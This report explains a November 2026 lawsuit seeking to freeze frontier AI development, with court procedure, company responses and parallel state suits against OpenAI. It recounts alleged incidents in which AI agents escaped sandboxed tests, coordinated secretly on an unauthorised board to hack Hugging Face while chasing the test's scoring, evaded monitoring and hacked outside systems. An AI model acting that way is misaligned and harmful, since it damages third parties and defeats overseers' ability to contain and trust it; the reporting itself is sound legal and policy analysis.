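# The November 2026 lawsuit to freeze frontier AI development: company responses and court proceedings

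## The lawsuit and what it asks the court to order

*Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. v. Anthropic PBC et al.* is a civil lawsuit that four American nonprofits filed on 12 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. The defendants are the companies behind Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and other frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The nonprofits want an injunction, a court order that a judge can enforce with penalties for contempt, to stop these companies from developing or releasing any system more capable than the best they had on the day of filing.

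When the plaintiffs sued, Congress had not regulated AI. President Trump had encouraged the companies to police themselves on safety but had also shown some openness to more guardrails, and Democrats had just won back Congress in the midterm elections, according to the Associated Press report *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (ABC News, 2026).

### The parties and their lawyers

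The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI (registered as Future Tech Insights Inc.). Public Citizen, a consumer group founded in 1971 that regularly litigates, announced the case in its *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online. The Alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, accused AI executives of pressing on with a technology they admit they "cannot reliably control", according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The groups allege that AI risks have forced them to divert resources from other planned work, a claim that bears on whether they have standing to sue.

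The lawsuit names seven defendants from five developers because a court order binds legal entities rather than brands. The defendants are Anthropic PBC, Google LLC, Meta Platforms Inc., OpenAI Group PBC, the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group), SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is not a defendant.

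The cover page of Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists three lawyers at the top. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, practises from Newark and needs the San Francisco court's permission to appear in the case. Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow LLP in Los Angeles and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which has a Washington address, both belong to the California bar. Platkin's firm had sued OpenAI in the same court in March 2026, weeks after the firm opened. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* describes the client in that case as a Pennsylvania woman who blamed ChatGPT for psychiatric harm. Unlike that conventional injury case, the November suit does not centre on an injured person and relies on the Unfair Competition Law.

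### One statute and five practices

The complaint is 63 pages long, according to the commentator Hetzscholdt (2026) in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*. It invokes only one statute, California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL, section 17200 and following of the Business and Professions Code), which lets courts enjoin unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Despite its name, the UCL is not limited to disputes between competitors.

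To challenge a business practice as "unlawful" under the UCL, a plaintiff shows that it violates some other law and then asks for an order against it. Lawyers call this borrowing. The nonprofits mainly borrow the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with health, safety or the use of property across a community, such as a factory whose fumes sicken a neighbourhood. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include both injury to health and obstruction of the free use of property. The plaintiffs allege both kinds, accusing the companies of endangering public health and of interfering with property such as computer systems. Hetzscholdt reads the complaint as also relying on the "unfair" part of the statute, which does not require a violation of another law.

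Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned news report, paraphrases the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

1. recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems;
2. developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
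4. deploying systems that hack the computers of third parties;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs define AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human intelligence in most or all cognitive domains. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human intelligence.

Some of these five fit the law of nuisance more easily than others. Courts already recognise breaking into someone else's computer as a wrong, and the plaintiffs say it has happened many times. Developing AGI is a research goal, so the plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge that pursuing it is itself an unreasonable interference with the public, before anyone has reached it. The UCL covers a business that "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice, so future harm is not automatically excluded, but the plaintiffs would still have to show why the proposed practice breaks the law.

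In support, they argue roughly that the companies do not fully understand how their systems work inside, and so have no reliable way to make them behave as intended. They add that the systems have already acted against those intentions. Because each new generation is more capable, they say, the same lack of control will cause greater harm, and competition pushes every company to keep going. Hetzscholdt objects that incomplete understanding is not the same as an inability to control, and that society permits aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict with complete certainty, because people can assess and manage the risks.

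The objection is strong against the claim that control is impossible. But the comparison helps the companies less than it may appear to, since a regulator has to approve a new airliner or drug before the public uses it. The plaintiffs make much the same comparison: "No other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable, they write. Neither analogy gives a judge, who has no licensing statute to apply, a reason to do the regulator's job.

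### The two orders

The plaintiffs ask the court to forbid the companies to build or release any AI that is "more capable" than the best systems they had on 12 November 2026. They also ask it to bar the defendants from using AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research and development aimed at more capable AI systems. EconoTimes and Hetzscholdt give closely matching descriptions of both requests.

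The first order covers development as well as deployment, so a company could not train a stronger model and keep it in-house. The order would not shut down existing systems. A Reuters report, Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), describes an order barring further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which a reader could take to mean that all work on those products must stop. Under the fuller description, the companies could keep selling their current models, and presumably could make them cheaper or safer, as long as no system became "more capable". A judge would have to decide what that phrase means.

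Without the second order, a company could obey the first and still have its AI systems design a successor during the freeze, then start training it the day the freeze ended. The word "autonomously" narrows the ban. It would cover a system that picks and runs experiments, but apparently not a human researcher who uses an AI tool to write code. Much actual research probably falls between those two cases.

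These orders fit awkwardly with the list of unlawful practices. Two of the five practices concern deploying systems that hack outsiders or can escape control, and the plaintiffs say that existing systems do both. Yet the orders would leave those systems in service. The freeze would cap the danger at its November 2026 level and leave the present harm to other remedies. That is consistent with the plaintiffs' view that today's frontier systems are the least capable, and so the least dangerous, there will ever be. But evidence of past break-ins then supports the orders only indirectly, by indicating what stronger systems would do.

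It is also unclear how long the freeze is meant to last. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026) describes a halt until safety guardrails and public accountability are in place. EconoTimes and Hetzscholdt mention no such condition. The difference may matter less in practice, because California's Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge modify or dissolve an injunction when the facts materially change, and a company with convincing new safeguards could request such a change.

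The plaintiffs do not seek damages, which are not available under the UCL. The California Supreme Court held in *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin Corp.* (2003) that a private plaintiff under this statute can obtain only an injunction and restitution, meaning the return of money or property that the defendant wrongly took. Apart from possible legal fees, the nonprofits can win only the court orders they are seeking.

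### The incidents and the warnings

The plaintiffs cite as evidence what AI systems have allegedly done and what the companies' leaders have said. The claims in the complaint are allegations until the plaintiffs prove them, but some have much better outside support than others.

The first allegation in the document is the best supported. The plaintiffs allege that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped their supposedly protected environments within OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, such as running code or using websites. The platform was Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been running internal tests of its models' hacking skills, and the agents found ways to communicate despite restrictions meant to keep them apart.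 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined the episode in August 2026. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Hetzscholdt notes that OpenAI has acknowledged the break-in and Hugging Face has published its own findings, so the companies can hardly deny that it happened, though they can dispute what it proves. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks in a test, which is not how customers ordinarily use ChatGPT, and a defence lawyer would call the episode a failure of one company's containment. The plaintiffs would answer that the companies claim to be able to provide that containment.

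After that incident, the plaintiffs say, reports emerged that several of the companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of other cases in which AI models attacked computers or slipped out of control without human direction. Platkin LLP's opening paragraph names four:

- an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library;
- unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database;
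- a false report to the Philadelphia police;
- the bypassing of a paywall around the State of Georgia's vote count data.

Getting around a paywall is much less serious than intruding on a health database, and the plaintiffs themselves describe the New Mexico episode as only an attempt. The press reports they cite link the first two incidents to OpenAI and the other two to Anthropic. The paragraph ties no named incident to Google, Meta or SpaceX, although the plaintiffs want the same freeze for all five developers.

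The plaintiffs cite warnings from every developer, though some are milder than others. Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that great companies would appear in the meantime. He also wrote that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and a three in four chance that it goes well. Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX, compared AI development to "summoning the demon" in 2014 and spoke of "civilization destruction" in 2023. A paper from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, treated AGI by 2030 as plausible and listed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave the mildest warning,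 acknowledging "many important concerns", including misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the need to keep humans in control of superintelligence.

Several of these remarks are about a decade old, and offhand comments about the end of the world are weak evidence of what any particular model will do. A document from the week the lawsuit was filed may carry more weight. According to the plaintiffs, Anthropic stated in an amended registration statement of 10 November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. US law requires a registration statement before a company sells shares to the public, and investors can sue over false statements in it, so company lawyers vet it closely. Companies also have a reason to list remote dangers there, because it is harder for investors to sue over a risk that was disclosed. The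 statement is good evidence that Anthropic knew of the risk, but much weaker evidence that the risk is likely.

### How a civil case moves through a California court

Filing a complaint starts a civil case, but defendants do not have to respond until they are served, meaning formally given the complaint and a summons. California's court rules give plaintiffs 60 days from filing to serve every defendant, so the nonprofits have until 11 January 2027. Once served, each defendant has 30 days to respond, and the two sides can agree on 15 more without asking the judge. Even if the nonprofits had served all seven defendants on the day they filed, no response would have been due before 14 December 2026.

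During the same 30 days, the defendants can try to move the case from state court to federal court, which is called removal. They do not need a judge's permission. Once they file a notice of removal, the state court must stop work on the case. If the federal court decides that the case does not belong there, it orders a remand, which sends the case back. Arguments over removal can take months before any judge considers the claims.

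A defendant that stays in state court will usually begin by filing a demurrer, California's equivalent of a motion to dismiss, arguing that the complaint is legally insufficient even if its facts are true. The judge therefore assumes that the agents did everything the plaintiffs allege, and METR's figures and Altman's remarks are not yet in dispute. Defendants can challenge standing, a plaintiff's legal right to bring a particular claim. They can also raise preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. A judge who sustains a demurrer often lets the plaintiffs amend the complaint.

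The plaintiffs can ask for a halt before any of this happens. At any point after filing, they can move for a preliminary injunction, which restrains a party while the case is undecided. The motion needs evidence, usually sworn written statements, so it could be the first time a judge weighs the incidents and warnings. If the judge grants it, the plaintiffs must post an undertaking, a bond to cover the defendants' losses if the injunction turns out to have been wrongly granted, and for companies of this size those losses could be enormous.

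If the claims survive, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side may ask for summary judgment, which a court grants without a trial if the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. A judge, not a jury, tries UCL claims. With some exceptions, state law requires a trial to begin within five years of filing. The court could issue a permanent injunction only after trial or summary judgment.

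The losing side can appeal a final judgment to the California Court of Appeal and then ask the California Supreme Court to hear the case, which that court may decline to do. A party can appeal an order granting or refusing an injunction without waiting for a final judgment. A defendant that loses a demurrer cannot appeal immediately and can only petition the Court of Appeal to step in early, which it seldom does.

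## What the companies and the court have done since the filing

Meta declined to comment on the day the nonprofits sued, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX did not immediately reply to reporters. No defendant had filed a response by 13 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, which also found no reported ruling.

A lack of response is normal one day into a California civil case. A company has at least 30 days to respond after it formally receives the papers, which may not happen for weeks.

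### What the companies told reporters

A Meta spokesperson declined to comment to Reuters on 12 November, according to the Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. Representatives of the other four developers did not immediately respond to Reuters. Associated Press, which broke the story the same day, at first received no response from any of the five.

The early hour probably explains some of the missing responses. ABC News last updated its copy of the AP story at 7:59 a.m. San Francisco time, before most offices there had opened. "Didn't immediately respond" could mean that a company ignored the question or that its press officer had not yet arrived. Meta did reply to Reuters, so somebody there must have seen the question and chosen not to answer it, but the reply neither admits nor denies anything.

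The companies also had good legal reasons to say little. The nonprofits built much of their complaint from executives' remarks. Courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, but section 1220 of California's Evidence Code makes an exception for a party's own statements when they are offered against it. The nonprofits could therefore use a quick reply such as "our systems are fully under control" as an exhibit alongside the account of the July break-in.

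A reply could also hurt the companies in other cases. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development. AP noted in its story on the nonprofits' suit that some AI chief executives have publicly supported a slowdown to let safety measures catch up. A company might naturally tell the nonprofits that it would slow down if its rivals did, but that would be awkward for a company accused of making such an agreement. Promising to keep building at full speed would avoid that problem but give the nonprofits a statement to use against the company. OpenAI had already faced a similar choice when Florida asked a judge to restrict its new models, and it made a public statement then.

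Anthropic had a further constraint because it was a week away from selling shares to the public. During an offering's "quiet period", US securities law restricts how a company may promote itself. A factual comment about a lawsuit would not necessarily break the rules, but companies in that position usually leave such subjects to their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's silence on 12 November is therefore even less informative than the other companies'.

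### What the companies must tell investors

A company that declines to comment on the lawsuit may still have to describe it in its securities filings. Item 103 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a company that registers shares to disclose any material pending lawsuit outside the routine litigation of its business, including the court, the filing date, the main parties, the alleged facts and the relief sought. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

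Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public filing for its share offering, is dated 26 October, 17 days before the nonprofits sued. The amendment that the plaintiffs quote is dated 10 November, two days before the lawsuit, so neither document could have described the case. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so the first major document that could describe the lawsuit is its final prospectus, which sets the price and completes the offering.

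It is unclear whether the lawsuit was material to Anthropic's investors. Item 103 lets a company leave out a suit that mainly seeks damages if the amount is no more than 10% of its current assets, but that exemption does not apply here because the nonprofits want no damages. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. An order against building any better model would threaten an AI developer's whole business, so even a small chance of one might be material. But a lawyer who thought the case had almost no chance of succeeding could reasonably have judged that a general warning about litigation was enough.

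Liability for misleading investors depends on what they knew when they agreed to buy, and the final prospectus often reaches them after that. If Anthropic's lawyers considered the suit material, they needed to tell investors about it before the sale, for example through another amendment or a short supplementary notice.

When companies disclose a lawsuit, they very often write that they believe the claim is without merit and will defend against it vigorously. Readers learn almost nothing from this routine wording. They would learn more if a company explained what it would do under a freeze, or estimated how much of its revenue depends on releasing better models. Such statements could matter later, when a judge compares the harm to each side.

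Both sides could use a passage in Anthropic's October filing about its duties as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic could cite this as evidence that it takes the risks seriously. The nonprofits could answer that a company with this purpose should not need a court order to stop. The nonprofits cannot enforce the duty themselves, though, because Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only stockholders with a large enough holding can do so.

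Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, already had public shareholders, and they normally report on litigation in their quarterly and annual filings. Both usually publish their third-quarter reports in late October, too early to cover a suit filed in November. Their annual reports for 2026 are due by 1 March 2027. They could announce the suit sooner, but no SEC rule specifically requires a company to file an immediate notice when somebody sues it. If they filed nothing about the case in November, they were following the ordinary timetable.

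### What was in the court file

The copy of the complaint that Platkin LLP published has a blank where the case number should be. A court clerk assigns the number when accepting a new case, so the firm presumably published the version it had prepared before filing. AP's story supports this explanation, because its reporter had the details before the working day began in San Francisco.

After a complaint is filed, the clerk issues a summons and the court sets a first case management conference, a scheduling meeting between the judge and the lawyers. The California Rules of Court require this conference within 180 days of filing, in this case by 11 May 2027. A complaint alone doesn't require a ruling, so before the conference a judge acts mostly when one side asks for something.

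Matthew Platkin, an out-of-state lawyer, needs the court's permission to appear in the case, and the first request could be a minor one for that permission. Judges commonly grant it to a qualified lawyer who works with a California colleague, as Platkin does. An early order may therefore decide only whether he can represent the plaintiffs.

The choice of judge is more important, and the first judge assigned may be replaced. Either side can designate the lawsuit as complex, a category for cases that need unusually close management, and San Francisco assigns each complex case to a single judge throughout. Each side can also remove one judge without proving bias, under section 170.6 of the Code of Civil Procedure. The seven defendants belong to five competing businesses, but they would normally have to share one challenge unless they could show that their interests in the case conflict.

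The nonprofits do not appear to have asked for an emergency halt when they sued. Neither AP nor Reuters mentioned a motion for a preliminary injunction or for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant faster and which can last until the judge hears the injunction motion. This is slightly surprising because the plaintiffs describe the danger as urgent and growing, and the companies may cite any long delay as evidence that there is no emergency. A short delay proves little, however. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 but did not ask the judge to restrict new models until September, and that motion was still pending in mid-November.

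The court lists the motions, proofs of service and orders in a case in its register of actions, which the public can search online by a party's name. If the defendants move the case to federal court, later entries will appear in PACER, the federal courts' public database.

### How the deadlines work

The companies' time to respond starts when they are served. Reading about the case in the news or downloading the complaint from Platkin's website does not count as service.

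A company that had filed nothing by early December would still be on time, even in the fastest possible case, where the nonprofits handed the papers to its authorised agent on 12 November. California does not count the day of service, so the thirtieth day under section 412.20 of the Code of Civil Procedure would be Saturday 12 December, and the deadline would move to Monday 14 December.

Other methods of service take longer. The plaintiffs can mail the papers with a form for the company to sign and return within 20 days, and service takes effect only on the day the company signs. If they had mailed the papers on 12 November and the company had signed on 2 December, the thirtieth day would be New Year's Day, so the response would be due on Monday 4 January 2027.

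Rule 3.110 of the California Rules of Court gives the plaintiffs until 11 January 2027 to serve the complaint. Service on that day would make a response due on 10 February. Missing the service deadline would not automatically end the case. A judge can extend the time, or order the plaintiffs to explain the delay and perhaps fine them.

Companies that plan to file a demurrer can often get more time. Section 430.41 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires them first to discuss their objections with the plaintiffs, who might fix some of the problems by amending the complaint. If the two sides cannot hold that discussion in time, a company that files a sworn statement that it tried in good faith gets 30 more days, without needing the plaintiffs' consent or a judge's approval.

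The table shows how much the date of service matters.

| Step | Latest date if served on 12 November 2026 | Latest date if served on 11 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Respond in state court | 14 December 2026 | 10 February 2027 |
| File a demurrer after the automatic 30-day extension | 13 January 2027 | 12 March 2027 |
| File a notice of removal to federal court | 14 December 2026 | 10 February 2027 |
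| Respond in federal court after removal on the last day | 21 December 2026 | 17 February 2027 |

A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1446, sets the removal deadline. The US Supreme Court held in *Murphy Brothers v. Michetti Pipe Stringing* (1999) that this period also starts with formal service, even if the defendant received a copy of the complaint earlier. The state-court extensions do not affect the removal deadline, so a company could agree with the nonprofits to respond at the end of February and still find that its chance to remove the case had expired in mid-December.

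The seven defendants may have seven different deadlines for removing the case to federal court. Suppose the plaintiffs served Meta on 16 November and one of the SpaceX companies on 11 January. Meta's time to remove would end on 16 December, but the SpaceX company could still file a notice until 10 February, and Meta could join it. In an ordinary removal, every defendant that the plaintiffs have served must agree, so a single served company that preferred the state court could block removal. The plaintiffs can limit the uncertainty about deadlines by serving all the defendants on the same day.

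California also lets a defendant file an anti-SLAPP motion (SLAPP stands for strategic lawsuit against public participation), a special motion to strike a lawsuit that targets protected speech or petitioning. A defendant normally has 60 days from service to file it, so the deadline would fall between 11 January and 12 March 2027. The motion usually halts the exchange of evidence until the judge decides it. If a company believes that building or releasing a model is a form of speech, it may first make that argument in this motion.

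When the companies respond, their first filings may still reveal little about the facts, because a demurrer does not dispute the complaint's allegations. If a company files an answer instead, and the plaintiffs did not swear to their complaint, California lets the company file a general denial, which can reject every allegation in one sentence. A company would probably submit detailed evidence about how it tests and contains its models only if it had to oppose a motion by the nonprofits for a preliminary injunction.

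A first ruling on the law could come fairly soon after a demurrer. California's rules call for a hearing within 35 days of the demurrer's filing, or on the court's first available date after that. If the plaintiffs had served everyone on 12 November and the companies had used their full 30 days but no extension, the hearing would fall in the second half of January 2027. If the plaintiffs had instead served them on the last permitted day and the companies had taken the automatic extension, it would fall in the middle of April. In large cases, lawyers often accept service for their clients in return for a longer schedule, which could add more weeks. A judge must approve any agreed extension beyond 15 days, so a longer one would appear in the register.

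## How the same companies have answered similar suits

When the nonprofits sued, OpenAI was already defending lawsuits by nine American states, and California sued it four days later. Subscribers to AI products had also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX for the opposite reason, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. OpenAI is the only developer sued in the ten state cases, so these eleven cases are much better evidence of how OpenAI behaves in court than of how its rivals do.

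| Who sued | Filed | Court | Main legal claims | What they want for AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June 2026 | Circuit court, Highlands County | Deceptive trade practices, negligence, public nuisance | No new OpenAI models without outside safeguards |
| Eight other states | 14 October 2026 | A state court in each state | Consumer protection laws | No self-improving OpenAI models unless they are aligned |
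| California | 16 November 2026 | San Francisco Superior Court | UCL, public nuisance | An injunction and an end to the alleged nuisance |
| AI subscribers | 18 September 2026 | Federal court, Northern District of California | Antitrust | No agreement among rivals to slow down |

### Florida's motion and OpenAI's short pause

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including public nuisance, the law the nonprofits mainly rely on. Most of the case is about what ChatGPT allegedly did to its users, such as giving information to school shooters and guidance on self-harm. Florida wants damages, the surrender of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

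OpenAI responded to Florida's suit by moving it to federal court. Florida had sued only under state law, but it had accused OpenAI of collecting young children's data in ways that would violate a federal privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. OpenAI argued that this reference to federal law made the suit a federal case, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). On 10 July Florida asked Judge Cannon to send the case back to state court and make OpenAI pay the state's legal costs. Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of stalling, Mealey's reported in *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

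Florida won that dispute. By 10 September, about three months after the state sued, the federal court had ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the claims and had sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

On 28 September the state asked that court for a temporary injunction, Florida's term for a preliminary injunction. The state wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The state also wants the company to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and to stop misrepresenting the product's safety. The proposed restrictions would also cover Altman, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

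Much of Florida's evidence for restricting new models is more recent than its lawsuit, which it filed on 1 June over a consumer product. The state cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempted hacks of US government websites. OpenAI could therefore argue that the motion goes beyond the claims in the case, although Florida could ask to amend its complaint. The nonprofits avoid this problem because they built their complaint around the incidents.

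Florida's lawyers also cited the industry's own calls for restraint. They wrote that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had his sailors do this so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Uthmeier said Altman could join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

OpenAI did not take up the offer. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" (Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*). Pusateri added that OpenAI had announced on Friday, 25 September, that it was pausing training of its most capable models, and that it would "resume only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place". On the day Florida filed its motion, OpenAI also cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1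 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

The pause ended on 1 October, three days after Pusateri's statement. OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had paused because a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, it then resumed both internal use of its frontier models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, this time without internet access during training.

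OpenAI can fairly say it kept its word, since it had promised to resume training once it had better safeguards and never promised a long pause. But OpenAI alone decided when the safeguards were good enough. For three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements, perhaps including the Florida judge, would have thought training was still on hold. In November, Claims Journal still repeated the statement about the pause without mentioning that the pause had ended.

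It was also OpenAI's second pause in about two months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI had presumably restarted at least some of that work before announcing the September pause. OpenAI could cite the two pauses as some evidence that it stops when something goes wrong, while plaintiffs could cite them as evidence that the pauses are short and the problem recurs.

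A judge usually has no reason to prohibit conduct that a defendant has truly abandoned. In *Madrid v. Perot Systems* (2005), a case under California's Unfair Competition Law, the California Court of Appeal said that an injunction requires a reasonable probability that the past conduct will recur. A company that has paused training can argue that there is nothing for a court to stop, but OpenAI can no longer make that argument because it has resumed training. It would now have to argue that its new safeguards work, which requires much more evidence.

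Outside evidence on OpenAI's defences is mixed. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research said in October that they had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year, according to BNN Bloomberg. Agents could have used one to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. The review came before the September pause, so it does not show that the October safeguards failed. OpenAI said it had patched everything affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

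Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to court records Reuters cites in the Claims Journal story. Reuters mentions no written opposition from OpenAI, so Pusateri's comments are the best available guide to its position. Pusateri also said OpenAI would work with Florida and other states on policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company".

### The eight states and the demand for alignment

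Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety* (Nagle, 2026) describes the suits as coordinated. Because the states filed separately, OpenAI faces eight judges, and winning one case would not end the others.

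The states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers. They say it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it, and then let it reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. They also complain about "cyberhacking agents" (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT.

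The states' most far-reaching demand is to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The nonprofits make a similar request, to stop AI systems from autonomously directing research into more capable ones, but they want this work stopped even if a company can prove alignment.

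The exception may be hard to use, because researchers have no agreed test that proves a model is aligned, and a model may behave well under testing because it recognises the test. A judge would have to choose between rival experts. If OpenAI has to prove alignment and nobody knows how, the conditional order would in effect ban self-improving models, at least for some years. OpenAI could still train stronger models by other means, which the nonprofits also want to prohibit.

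OpenAI's published answer was about children. The company said it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competing products lack, and pointed to parental controls and break reminders, Newsroom America reported. It conceded that no system can be perfect and again asked for industry-wide policies. The quoted statement does not address self-improving models.

OpenAI did not respond to Reuters after the states sued, though other outlets quoted this statement. A month later, Reuters summarized the eight suits and mentioned no ruling in any of them.

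### California's case in the same courthouse

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its cover the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets authorised public officials abate a public nuisance. Abating a nuisance means removing it, for example by cleaning up polluted ground, and courts have sometimes made defendants pay for the work.

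Bonta's lawyers describe many of the same events as the nonprofits but draw a different conclusion. They allege that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the weeks before. They dismiss talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. In their view, the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. They also write that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs and economic growth if companies develop it safely.

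The nonprofits argue that the companies must stop making these systems stronger because nobody can reliably control them. Bonta's argument implies that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with reasonable care. OpenAI might quote the state's complaint against the nonprofits, since a problem that better security can fix does not require a freeze. But doing so would come close to admitting that its security was inadequate, which is central to Bonta's case.

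The state also has evidence that the nonprofits lack. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Florida cites a much larger figure from Axios, which reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The two counts probably define incidents differently, and a court would need to know each company's definition before relying on either.

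OpenAI's conduct before the suit is the closest thing to an answer so far. Bonta's lawyers say OpenAI responded to their subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence) with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to withhold material, such as protecting security details that hackers could use. Its formal response to the complaint was not due before 16 December, even if the state served the company on the day of filing.

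Unlike private plaintiffs, public prosecutors can also collect civil penalties under the UCL of up to $2,500 per violation. Eighty violations would cost OpenAI at most $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of its size. Penalties for deception could be far larger because ChatGPT has many users in California. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case under the state's related false-advertising law, the California Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people to whom the sellers made false statements. Bonta can therefore bargain over penalties, while the nonprofits can offer OpenAI only an end to their request for a freeze.

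One judge may end up hearing both cases. Under Rule 3.300 of the California Rules of Court, cases are related if, among other grounds, they arise from substantially the same events and raise substantially the same questions, or if hearing them separately would make two judges duplicate a lot of work. A party that knows of a related case must file a notice within 15 days. For ordinary civil cases in the same court, the judge with the earliest-filed case decides whether to take them all. Here, that would be the judge in the nonprofits' case, which was filed four days before the other.

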